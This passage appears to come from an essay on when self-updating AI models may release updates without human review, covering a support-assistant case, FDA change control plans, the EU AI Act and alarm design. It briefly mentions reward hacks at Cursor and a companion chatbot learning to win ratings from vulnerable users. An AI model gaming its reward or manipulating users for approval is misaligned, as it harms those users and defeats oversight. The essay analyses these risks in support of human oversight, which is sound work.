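The comparison also isn't randomised, so an edit will look good or bad depending on how difficult the requests that follow it happen to be. Randomly splitting conversations between the two versions would solve this without more human review.

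Costa tested the system on his own technical support work at Adobe. Working full-time, he had resolved about 50 tickets a month. In his first month with the assistant, he resolved 120 while working only mornings. The system updated its instructions 80 times over about 300 sessions, so if it tested the updates one at a time, each had fewer than four sessions. Even with four ratings on each side and the same standard deviation, an edit would need to raise the average rating by about 1.4 stars to pass. The ratings can't have been much use for judging most of these edits individually, and Costa himself rolled back about a quarter of the early ones. The study is better evidence that an expert can teach an assistant than that a rating gate can replace the expert's review.

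One update shows that the setting was favourable because the user knew the right answer and anyone could later read the resulting rule and delete it. The assistant had blamed scheduled background jobs for high memory use in a web-server process, and Costa told it that those jobs run in a different process. The system turned his correction into a rule, and when he presented the same problem in a new session, the assistant identified the cause in its first reply.

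### Approving a range of changes in advance

A person can also approve a type of update once, along with the tests each update must pass, instead of approving every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does this through predetermined change control plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the planned changes, its methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

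For example, the maker of a program that detects skin cancer might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new cameras. The plan could require each version to find at least 95% of the melanomas in a reserved set of images. To prevent bio-creep, it could also require each version to do no worse than the one the FDA first reviewed. The plan would not cover using the program to diagnose a different disease.

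Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new submission. The guidance isn't legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The guidance removes only the regulator's repeated review. The manufacturer still has to validate each update, and the idea of a plan doesn't prevent it from having its own experts approve each one.

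The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Normally a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. Such loops are a danger for a model that trains on its own conversations.

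Both approaches require describing a change before it happens. This is feasible for new camera images but much harder for a general assistant that rewrites its own weights. A regulator couldn't tell from a limit on the size of a weight change how the model's advice might change, so the plan has to limit what the updated model does, for instance which questions it may answer and how many errors it may make. Such limits are harder to write for a model that answers more kinds of question.

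### When automatic release is reasonable

A developer who wants to release updates automatically can check six conditions. The answers differ for a coding assistant, a companion chatbot, and a medical adviser for patients.

| Condition | Coding assistant | Companion chatbot | Medical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and truthful feedback | Mostly, but some faults take months to appear | Fast, but users may like what harms them | Often slow, and patients can't easily judge the advice |
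| Narrow task | Fairly narrow | No | Only with a short list of permitted questions |
| Small, reversible harm | Usually, if users keep backups and check important edits | Dependence and damaged relationships are hard to undo | Wrong advice can cause permanent injury |
| Hidden tests | Practical, with private programming tasks | Difficult, because harm can develop over months | Practical but expensive, with cases written by doctors |
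| Bounded changes | Fixed permissions and a limit on each update | Hard to define for a personality | Possible with a plan approved in advance |
| Alarms that stop the loop | Falling edit rate, discarded examples, deleted files | Rising agreement, long sessions, signs of dependence | Missed emergencies, wrong doses, advice outside the permitted list |

A high score on four conditions can't make up for failing the first or third. Better tests and alarms can reduce the number of bad updates, but if the feedback rewards harm, every round of training still pushes the model toward it. If the harm is permanent, a rollback can't undo it for the people already affected.

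The coding assistant is the best candidate for automatic updates, and Cursor's experience supports releasing them without approval when they affect ordinary edits that a programmer will see. A person should still approve changes to the reward and to what the assistant may do without asking, such as deleting a database or publishing code. The reward needs this check because both of Cursor's reward hacks came from mistakes in how it calculated or collected rewards.

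The companion chatbot is a poor candidate for automatic updates, even though it may have plenty of users who give instant feedback. More data would make the model better at earning good ratings, including from people who are lonely or easily led. A developer could automate updates that only make the chatbot faster, if tests show that its answers stay the same. For updates that train it on users' approval, people who don't depend on the ratings need to do a slower check of how those users are doing.

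In the medical adviser's case, automatic release makes sense for updates to work such as the layout of appointment letters, and perhaps for a few types of change that experts have approved in advance. Updates that could alter a diagnosis or a dose should wait for a doctor's review unless they are one of those approved types.

Alarms have to take effect without waiting for a person. If a version is released every five hours and someone takes two days to respond to a warning, nine newer versions will have gone out, each trained partly on conversations with a faulty predecessor. The alarm should therefore stop training as well as releases, and restore the last version known to be good. If the developer watches ten measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per release, then at about five releases a day the loop would stop unnecessarily about once every two days. For a coding assistant,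 each false alarm would delay updates by a few hours and take some of an engineer's time.
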